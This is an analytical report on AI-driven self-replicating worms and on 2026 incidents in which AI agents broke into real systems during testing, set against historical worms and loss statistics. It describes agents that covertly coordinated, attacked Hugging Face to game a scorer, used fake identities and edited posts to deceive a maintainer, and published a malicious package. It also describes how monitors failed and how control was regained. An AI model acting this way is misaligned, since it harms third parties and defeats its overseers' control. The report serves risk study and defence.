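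In the main test, a model had to spread across eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The experiment therefore did not produce a worm that could run entirely on the devices it infected.

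The test conditions also favoured the worm. Each simulated device had an open connection that required no password, and the researchers had removed some other security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Some cheap television boxes leave the factory with that connection open, as Volný notes in *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, so the assumption is realistic for part of the market.

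Smaller models could do parts of the job. Qwen3.5-9B set up the software needed to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware. Its success rate on this task rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed notes to the next, Volný reports. Earlier worms did not improve during an outbreak, so a worm that learned this way would overcome another of their limits.

The researchers had to divide one 26-billion-parameter model among 15 real television boxes, which cost about $55 each and together produced only about one word every three seconds. At the speeds they measured, setting up the 9-billion-parameter model on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours, and setting up the larger one would take 71 to 150 hours. Sending files of several gigabytes and linking the boxes would also create enough traffic to make the worm easy to notice.

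If each copy of a worm produced another every 28 hours, 21 doublings would give two million copies in about 25 days. At 51 hours per copy, it would take about six weeks. Tom's Hardware calculates that one copy would need about 6,300 years to infect two million devices, even at the fastest set-up speed, but this makes the threat sound more remote than it is because the copies would work at the same time. Both doubling estimates assume that every attempt succeeds, that new targets are easy to find and that nobody removes a copy. The Toronto worm's steady growth is a good reason to doubt that a real outbreak would keep doubling.

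Anthropic estimates that two million infected boxes would also provide only about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a type of GPU common in data centres. That might be enough to keep the worm spreading, but it would not support a large, capable AI system.

Zhou and Freeman project that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The projection uses an index of general ability, so it is only indirect evidence about this task. Even a more capable small model would still run slowly on a television box.

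### The objections and the missing defenders

Outside specialists disagreed about how worrying these results were. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI projects at HIM Business School, described Palisade's result as "a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. He is right that it involved nothing more mysterious, but earlier worms lacked a planner, and having one lets a worm keep spreading after owners have patched one flaw.

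Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* reported similar disagreement over the Toronto worm. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American the study was a "wake-up call". He was not directly involved but did comment on the manuscript, according to the paper.

Guan and colleagues argue that the worm's failures reflect the limits of a small current model and that they deliberately left out features for avoiding detection, so a later worm might have neither weakness. Their argument is convincing about the errors in the worm's code, which better models should make less often, but less so about the test network, where every machine had a flaw and could contact every other machine. A better model could find more flaws, but it could not easily cross a well-designed barrier between networks. The researchers themselves call their open network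 a worst case and recommend segmentation.

None of the three groups gave its worm a destructive payload or tested it against people trying to stop it. The experiments are therefore evidence about how such worms might spread, not about how much damage they would do or how fast victims could recover. The lack of a payload is little reassurance, because the researchers chose to leave it out.

The researchers also told the models to spread. The UK's AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate without such a prompt in its tests, according to a December 2025 report that Air and colleagues cite. A later experiment at Anthropic came closer to unprompted replication. Researchers asked three copies of the same Claude model to translate one shared program into different programming languages, which gave them conflicting goals. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents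 to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the copies used self-replicating malware against each other.

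## The unauthorised agent actions of 2026 and what limited their harm

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, broke into real systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The researchers who built adaptive worms, by contrast, had told their models to attack. Most of the known break-ins happened while OpenAI, Anthropic or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could hack. As far as anyone has reported, the break-ins did little lasting damage.

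None of these agents was a self-sustaining worm. Nobody has reported one copying its model to a victim's machine, so they all depended on computers that their developers or testers controlled. Once the developers or testers noticed an attack, they could end it by stopping the test.

### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without Internet access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered each other through a shared software server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them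 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to reject flags obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents obtained their flags, so the attack gained them nothing.

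OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and some other private data, and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and messaging system. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrative control over several groups of servers. With that access they could presumably have erased data or shut down services, but neither would have helped them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

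The agents' scruples did much less to limit the harm. METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Yet over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in because they thought it would help the group.

The agents' narrow aim doesn't explain why the attack ended. A large share of their runs stopped at the same time early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, and METR doesn't know why. The remaining agents had found little that would help them trick the scorer, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

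The agents had already accidentally caused one outage on 4 July, when their heavy use of OpenAI's shared server made it fail, much as copies of the Morris worm overloaded their hosts in 1988.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not assess how far the intrusion went, so the figures for what the agents reached come from OpenAI.

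### Real companies in a simulated exercise

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases found among 141,006 test runs, and a later Anthropic assessment adds a fourth. In each case, the instructions told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without Internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

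One version, Claude Opus 4.7, was only looking for a flag when it attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. According to the first account, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to the later one, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

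In another case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. In July, Anthropic took this apparent restraint as a hopeful sign. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by luck the first time. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

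In the case most like a worm, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed and ran it in about an hour, before PyPI's automatic security checks removed it. One of the systems belonged to a security company, and Claude stole credentials from it and used them to enter the company's database.

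The npm worms used stolen credentials to infect more packages, but Anthropic reports nothing similar in this case. The package also had few potential victims, because its name came from the fictional company's instructions and nobody was already using it. An hour's delay would have mattered much more for popular packages like those in the ChainDrop wave.

In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but attacked about as often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model did not appear to be trying to do damage, but it risked damage to finish its task.

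### A maintainer who refused the code

AISI had given its agents Internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

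AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that several attempts had nearly succeeded, because only an alert person had stopped them. One refusal is also little evidence of how often other maintainers would refuse. The agent was only trying to complete the exercise, an aim as narrow as those of the agents at Hugging Face. But if the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have harmed everyone who installed it, regardless of that aim.

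### A government statistics portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine, not taking a hacking test. On 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files and written a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, deleted anything or kept its access.

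The portal was an old system, separate from the rest of Medicare, and held only aggregate figures. This separation limited what the agent could reach, and the agent was looking only for spending statistics. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Human attackers with a different aim have done far more harm in Australia. In 2022, the health insurer Medibank lost personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

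### How long it took to notice

| Case | Unauthorised activity | First detection | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August or later | A second search of old test records |
| Anthropic, the other three cases | From April | 24 July | A search of old test records |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI's review of old records |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face's own defences |
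| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving a test system |

AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its alert, although the agents had been active for up to three days. Hugging Face also contained the attack on its systems quickly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July, after its monitoring had detected agents breaking into its own systems. OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if the agents had left those systems alone.

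In most of the other cases, the victims did not notice the intrusions. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* also reported that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not detected them, and that Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. Fast repair can't explain why these cases did little harm, because the victims didn't know there was anything to repair.

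The Medicare case also involved long delays after detection. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox for tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An agent that had kept its access could have used it for almost twelve weeks before Services Australia knew. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to establish more facts first, and admitted its response "was not good enough".

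The known cases are a minimum, because finding them takes a deliberate and expensive search. Anthropic missed the January case in its first review and, after finding it, widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of records, which few smaller developers could afford.

### Missed warnings and repeat incidents

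OpenAI had several chances to learn from smaller failures before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the Internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concluded that the company failed to act on several warnings.

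After the outage on 4 July, staff found that agents had gained administrative control of the shared server, so they rebuilt it, blocked the flaw the agents had used and withdrew the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the Internet again just after midnight UTC and set up a new message board later that day. The people who handled the outage hadn't known about the first board or understood its importance. They had repaired one flaw, but the agents found others. An adaptive worm would make patching difficult in the same way.

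The agents had also learned from the earlier failures, so a failure that did little damage made later ones easier. During the weeks when the first message board was in use, OpenAI trained the model that led the attack. It later found that in one of that model's training runs, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrative control of the server.

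Between 20 and 29 July, OpenAI restricted network access and shut down the models in the research family behind the attack. It also delayed its largest training runs and expanded automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says the expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

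That claim comes from a test on an incident OpenAI had already studied. Anthropic's results are a reason for caution, because one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and has since set security requirements for outside testers. Its newer models also did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after their output had correctly identified the setting as a simulation, so it is unknown how they would act on the real Internet. METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's cases, initially for eight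 weeks.

Some organisations learned from OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July faster than others. Anthropic began its review two days later and found three cases within a day. But AISI's agents began acting against real people on 25 July, four days after the disclosure. AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider open Internet access as models improved. It now has to justify that access for each test, and is adding live monitoring and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation had also found cases from July, and that some of the attempts the two organisations described had succeeded.

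Later disclosures are harder to interpret. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI revealed six other cases of misbehaviour in September. By the time of Kwon's hearing, the company had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. OpenAI was searching old records at the time, so the rising count doesn't establish whether its agents were behaving worse than before July or whether the new safeguards were working. Outsiders still depend mostly on the companies to report such incidents. Australia is considering making those reports compulsory, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

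## Which explanations hold, and whether they apply to AI failures

No single explanation accounts for every case. The table compares seven explanations across seven worms or groups of worms and the AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026. "Yes" means a factor clearly limited the damage, "partly" means it helped in some places, and "no" means it was absent or failed. A dash means the case didn't test the factor or the evidence is too thin to judge.

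| Explanation | Morris | Slammer | Witty | Conficker | npm worms | WannaCry | NotPetya | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No destructive payload | yes | yes | no | yes | partly | no | no | – |
| Aims of the author or agent | partly | – | partly | yes | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Small vulnerable population | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | partly | partly |
| Segmentation and redundancy | partly | partly | – | – | – | partly | partly | partly |
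| Patching | no | partly | no | partly | – | partly | partly | no |
| Fast repair | yes | yes | no | – | partly | partly | partly | no |
| Luck | partly | partly | – | – | partly | yes | partly | partly |

So few computers were vulnerable to Slammer and Witty that both worms would have stayed far below catastrophic scale whatever else had happened. That doesn't explain Conficker, which reached millions of computers. It left most of them usable because its operator wanted to exploit them. NotPetya's makers wanted destruction, but they released it through one country's accounting software.

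WannaCry had the fewest limits, and a researcher accidentally prevented most of its damage, which raises the question of what would have happened without him.

### WannaCry without the off-switch

GovAI estimated what a worst-case version of WannaCry would have cost in 2017. One of its methods assumed that the worm had no off-switch and used a flaw nobody had patched, which would have exposed about 400 million Windows computers. Infections by the actual worm had been doubling roughly every 1.2 hours, and with this method, GovAI estimated the damage at $2 billion when the worm's off-switch took effect. If infections and damage had kept growing at that rate, losses would have reached $674 billion after ten more hours and $2.2 trillion after twelve. The catastrophic threshold for that year was about $800 billion.

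GovAI considers these figures too high. The worm would have spread more slowly once it had infected a third to a half of its targets, giving owners time to disconnect or patch the rest. Costs also don't rise in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the others adds less. Other methods gave $25 billion, which covers only replacement computers, and $408 billion, which relies on the doubtful figure for Ukraine's lost output. GovAI's final worst-case estimate is around $100 billion.

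That is close to Weaver and Paxson's higher case and about half the worst of the Bashe scenarios. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both sources imply a cost of $1,000 to $3,000 per machine and neither tests what happens if repair takes months. GovAI also points out that a worm could delay its payload until it had infected a large number of systems. This would give defenders less chance to respond and weaken the main reason for lowering the trillion-dollar figures. GovAI adds that such a worm would be harder to write, which is less of an obstacle for an attacker with a capable AI model.

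### What a capable agent could remove

The attackers' aims and skill limited the damage from worms, as did the fact that the worms used fixed, built-in methods and could not respond to defenders. Damage also stayed limited because victims ran different systems on separate networks, kept backups and could do some work by hand.

Lack of skill is the limit on attackers that AI removes most directly. GovAI cites a study of malware in which the average effort to write a program rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. ILOVEYOU took about two person-weeks. WannaCry and NotPetya probably took at least a person-year of state-level work, and both relied on a leaked exploit. GovAI calls such tools "elite exploits" because they need no action by the victim, give the attacker extensive control and work against widely used software. It considers them the main bottleneck for destructive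 worms.

In GovAI's 2025 survey, the median expert expected that by 2031 AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months, and the median forecaster expected this by 2029. GovAI now thinks both dates look conservative because of Claude Mythos, though it hasn't studied that model's exploits in depth.

The Toronto worm showed that the limit imposed by fixed methods can also be removed. Guan and colleagues explain that attackers used to have to choose between tailoring an attack to one victim at great expense and releasing a cheap worm that worked only where its built-in exploits did. An adaptive worm tailors its attacks and still spreads cheaply.

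A worm that runs on an AI model needs computing power, which older worms hardly needed. Slammer fitted into one small packet, while the largest model that Air and colleagues copied was about 119 gigabytes, and each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. An agent with money could rent machines instead of breaking into them, since a GPU that can run the smaller models costs $1 to $2 an hour. An agent running on its developer's servers would also have to steal its own weights or find a substitute model.

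Older worms couldn't respond to defenders unless their authors sent updates, as Conficker's did. OpenAI's agents found new flaws after staff had closed the first. To do this on victims' machines, a worm would need some copies to survive each clean-up and a way to share what they had found. Guan and colleagues warn that a future worm could also hide by using its administrator access to clean logs or imitate normal traffic. A worm copying its own model might also go unnoticed at companies that work with AI, where Air and colleagues note that large model transfers are routine.

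Greater ability doesn't by itself change an agent's aims. The agents of 2026 did little lasting harm partly because destruction wouldn't have helped them with their tasks. That reason no longer applies if a user wants destruction or if damage happens to serve the task, and neither requires any technical advance. Better control over worms could also make states less cautious. Guan and colleagues suggest that a state could combine an adaptive worm with careful targeting. States would then have less reason to hold back for fear of another NotPetya, although a well-targeted worm would also hit fewer bystanders.

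An agent could only weaken the limits that the world sets:

- **Varied systems.** The Toronto worm moved between Linux and Windows, but it struggled with Windows commands and with unfamiliar web applications. A better model would probably struggle less.
- **Separate networks.** An agent can use stolen passwords or a shared supplier to get from one organisation to another. If no connection exists, it needs a person or a device to carry it across, as Stuxnet did.
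- **Backups.** An agent could destroy any copy it can reach over the network. It couldn't touch a disk in a cupboard, so it would have to stay hidden until the offline copies were too old to be useful.
- **Manual fallback.** Software can't stop a trained engineer from operating a switch by hand. An attacker could only hope to outlast the staff or mislead them about the state of the equipment.

These protections can also weaken without any attacker. Owners replace manual controls, move backups online and connect networks that used to be separate, usually for good commercial reasons.

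Separate networks, backups and manual work would matter most against a capable agent, but past outbreaks provide the least evidence about them. In most outbreaks, the attacker's own limits stopped the damage before these defenses were tested, so the table has no "yes" for segmentation and redundancy.

### The argument that early failures will be bounded

Few writers on either side of the debate over AI risk discuss worms at length, and those who do mostly use them as a warning. *Recurrent Challenges in Autonomous Systems* (Hurst, 2025) links the Morris worm and Stuxnet to modern AI, and argues that even simple autonomous code can cause widespread disruption. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, lists Morris, ILOVEYOU, Conficker, Stuxnet and WannaCry as evidence that nobody could simply switch off an AI that had spread. The post overstates its case when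 it says that unplugging machines did little each time, because defenders stopped the Morris worm within days and registering one web address stopped most of WannaCry's damage.

Johansmeyer draws the opposite lesson from worms, but about computer attacks in general. He wants scholars to give up "doomsday prophecy" for a view that takes account of 27 years of experience. He also argues that governments should spend more on recovery and less on deterrence, because economies can absorb the losses. To apply this to AI, one has to combine it with claims that other people make about how AI failures will develop. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

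1. The first AI systems to cause serious harm will be too limited to cause a catastrophe.
2. Society can absorb and repair harm on that scale, as it has after every worm.
3. Each failure will expose weaknesses that people can fix before more capable systems arrive.
4. Later failures will be similar enough to earlier ones for those fixes to work.
5. AI failures will therefore stay bounded while people learn to control the technology.

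A participant in the LessWrong discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* accepts something like the third premise but not the fourth. He expects people to "stamp out all of the other failures gradually", which would leave only AI systems that wait for a good opportunity to turn on people. He thinks the earlier failures would help at that point only if people are willing to generalise far enough from them. The opposing view in the discussion is that an AI could give a useful warning only within a very narrow range of capability.

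Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument more thoroughly in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. They deny that harm grows smoothly with ability. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. In their view, a superintelligent system that wanted to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so the first serious failure would leave humanity no second try. Any earlier disaster would come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might conclude that they needed to build better defensive AI faster.

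They also doubt that AI developers can learn from failures the way engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes to particular wires and materials, and it went on to land astronauts on the Moon in six of seven attempts. AI developers, by contrast, retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

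The history of worms supports part of this reply. Their damage didn't grow smoothly, since one check in WannaCry's code probably made at least a tenfold difference. Defenders could also take a worm apart and read every instruction, which AI developers can't do with their models. Teams at Berkeley and MIT did this with the Morris worm in two days.

The events of 2026 fit the reply less well. OpenAI found one probable cause of the Hugging Face attack in its training, and both OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed some of their work. In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly call the response to earlier warnings a shrug, but that description is now out of date. It remains unknown whether the repairs address the underlying cause, and Anthropic's newer models still sometimes took severely harmful actions in simulation.

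The central disagreement is over the fourth premise. The worm record supports the view that society can absorb the kinds of failure it has already seen. It doesn't show whether a system able to plan around its overseers would fail in the same way, because no worm could do that.

### What 24 events can rule out

None of the 24 events on Johansmeyer's list was catastrophic. Suppose each had the same chance *p* of becoming a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none would be

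(1 − *p*)^24

If each event has a probability *p* of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 24 events falls to 5% when *p* is about 12%, so 12% is the 95% upper bound on the risk per event. This bound rules out very little, because at the average rate of 24 events in 27 years, a 12% risk per event would mean about a two-in-three chance of a catastrophe within a decade.

The calculation also assumes that the events are alike, but they include a faulty update, a data theft and worms with no payload. The bound rises quickly as the comparison is narrowed to events that more closely resemble a destructive worm.

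| Events counted | Number | 95% upper bound per event |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 24 | 12% |
| Worms and viruses | 18 | 15% |
| Events after 2007 | 8 | 31% |
| Worms that damaged data | 4 | 53% |
| Worms that damaged data and spread without human help | 2 | 78% |
| Worms directed by an AI model | 0 | no bound |

These percentages are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. They are the highest values consistent with no catastrophe having occurred. GovAI counts ILOVEYOU, SirCam, WannaCry and NotPetya as the four worms that damaged data. Adding Klez and the Chernobyl virus would make six events and lower the bound for this group to 39%.

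The events were also not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated events would. WannaCry and NotPetya used the same leaked exploit within two months of each other, and many of the early worms relied on people opening email attachments. A change such as cheap, capable AI could also raise the risk of every later event at once.

Counting catastrophes ignores how large the other losses were. SoBig and MyDoom account for 41% of the total on the list, and the four largest events for 61%. Such uneven losses suggest a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the largest event so far is a poor guide to how large the next one could be. A common model is the power law:

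P(loss > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^*α*

Here *m* is the smallest loss counted, $0.8 billion, and a lower *α* means a heavier tail. The best fit to Johansmeyer's 24 losses has an *α* of about 0.5, which gives each event a 2.9% chance of reaching $1 trillion. At that rate, 24 events would include no catastrophe about half the time, so the absence of one doesn't rule out a tail this heavy.

The result depends heavily on the data and the choice of curve. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, fits the list about as well as the power law.

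| Curve and data | Chance that an event reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| Power law, all 24 events | 2.9% |
| Power law, without the six events that probably rest on mi2g's figures | 0.7% |
| Power law, eight events after 2007 | 0.3% |
| Log-normal, all 24 events | about 0.01% |

The highest figure is probably too high. A power law with an *α* below 1 has no finite average, which is impossible for losses in a finite economy, and mi2g's doubtful estimates make the tail look heavier. But 24 losses are too few to show which curve is right, and the estimates differ by a factor of roughly 200.

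Eling argues that past losses alone aren't enough to estimate the extremes, because attackers change their methods and victims often hide what happened. He and two co-authors instead modelled six severe scenarios for the United States. They assumed that an attack shuts down part of one or more industries, then calculated how the shortage spreads to dependent industries and shrinks as the affected industries recover. The costliest scenario, an attack on hospitals, cost between $6.2 billion and $62.1 billion, depending mainly on how fast the hospitals recovered. The upper figure is 0.3% of American output. A simultaneous attack on several industries cost $24 billion to $47 billion.

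These results support the view that damage is bounded, but the scenarios assume recovery within weeks, which a capable attacker would try to prevent. Some of the figures may also be too low. The modelled American loss from a major cloud provider's failure was no more than $1.3 billion, while one estimate of the loss from the CrowdStrike outage was $5.4 billion for the largest American companies alone.

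After 2007, events on the list became rarer and caused smaller losses, which suggests a lower risk. If the power law for the recent events were right, a trillion-dollar loss would occur about once in 700 years, compared with once in 40 years under the power law for the whole list. Johansmeyer thinks 2017, the year of WannaCry and NotPetya, now looks like the extreme case.

Whether the lower risk will last depends on why losses fell. Johansmeyer credits the growing maturity of the field. GovAI agrees that defences improved, but attributes the fall to unskilled attackers losing the ability to launch large worms. It points out that the only worms on the list after 2009 appeared shortly after a leak of state-made exploits. Both explanations can be right, because better defences raised the skill an attacker needed. But if scarce skill kept losses low, AI could raise them again by making that skill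 more common, even if defences don't weaken.

### Repeated warnings

Defenders had many chances to learn from worms while the damage was tolerable, and they used some of those chances well. Microsoft introduced regular patches in 2003 because of the worms of that period. According to GovAI, the share of Windows XP users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90% after Microsoft changed the default settings in 2004. Most early worms had spread by email, and by then Microsoft's filters were also catching more than 90% of unwanted email. If the lessons from AI failures are as clear and the damage is as tolerable, developers could make similar progress.

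The best reply is that defenders learned these lessons with limited damage because the attackers held back or lacked ability. A Slammer that erased disks would have taught the same lesson about patching but done far more damage. The lessons were also useful because the next worm usually relied on the same kind of security weakness as the last.

People don't always act on a warning either. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of COVID-19. Experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause, yet governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Another LessWrong post, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, sets out criteria for a warning that works, including that it is likely to happen and comes early enough for people to react. The post applies these criteria to AI-caused pandemics, military accidents and attacks on infrastructure, and concludes that there may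 be no warning that would bring an adequate response.

### Attackers who want maximum harm

Very few people have tried to do as much damage as possible with a worm. GovAI thinks about a quarter of the 17 worms it studied may have been intended to cause broad destruction. Of these, only ILOVEYOU damaged data, and it needed people to open an attachment. No worm in the study combined a creator who wanted worldwide destruction, a payload that destroyed data, and the ability to spread by itself. There are therefore almost no past examples of the worst case.

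But this rarity is arguably evidence in itself. The reasons that have held back states and criminals, such as fear of retaliation or prison, won't disappear as worms become easier to write. GovAI knows of no terrorist group that has launched a significant data-damaging worm.

But the reasons don't apply equally to everyone. Before 2005, individuals regularly released worms that infected thousands or millions of computers, despite the risk of arrest. GovAI expects that at least some individuals would release destructive worms if they could. The motives of the few people with the skill matter most now, but if millions had it, the most destructive among them would matter more than the typical one. An AI agent acting on its own might not respond to the threat of prison or sanctions.

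### AI for defence

Defenders will have capable AI too, and they start with some advantages, since they can read their own source code and test their systems without having to hide. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker arrives. Companies can also give defenders new models first. Most respondents to the GovAI survey thought that a four-month head start for vetted defenders would reduce the risk from worms, compared with immediate release to everyone, though several doubted that four months would be enough.

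The main difficulty is that owners already install patches slowly, so finding more flaws could leave them further behind. Guan and colleagues therefore call for faster deployment and for automated tools that check whether a patch works. Such tools would help most with ordinary servers and office computers, and much less with a hospital scanner that only its supplier may update or a television box that nobody maintains.

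Fast automated repair also requires software with extensive control over many organisations' computers, which is itself a danger, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. A defensive agent would need access like that of CrowdStrike's program and would make more decisions without a person checking them. An attacker who took over the agent, or a serious mistake by the agent, could affect every organisation it protected at once.
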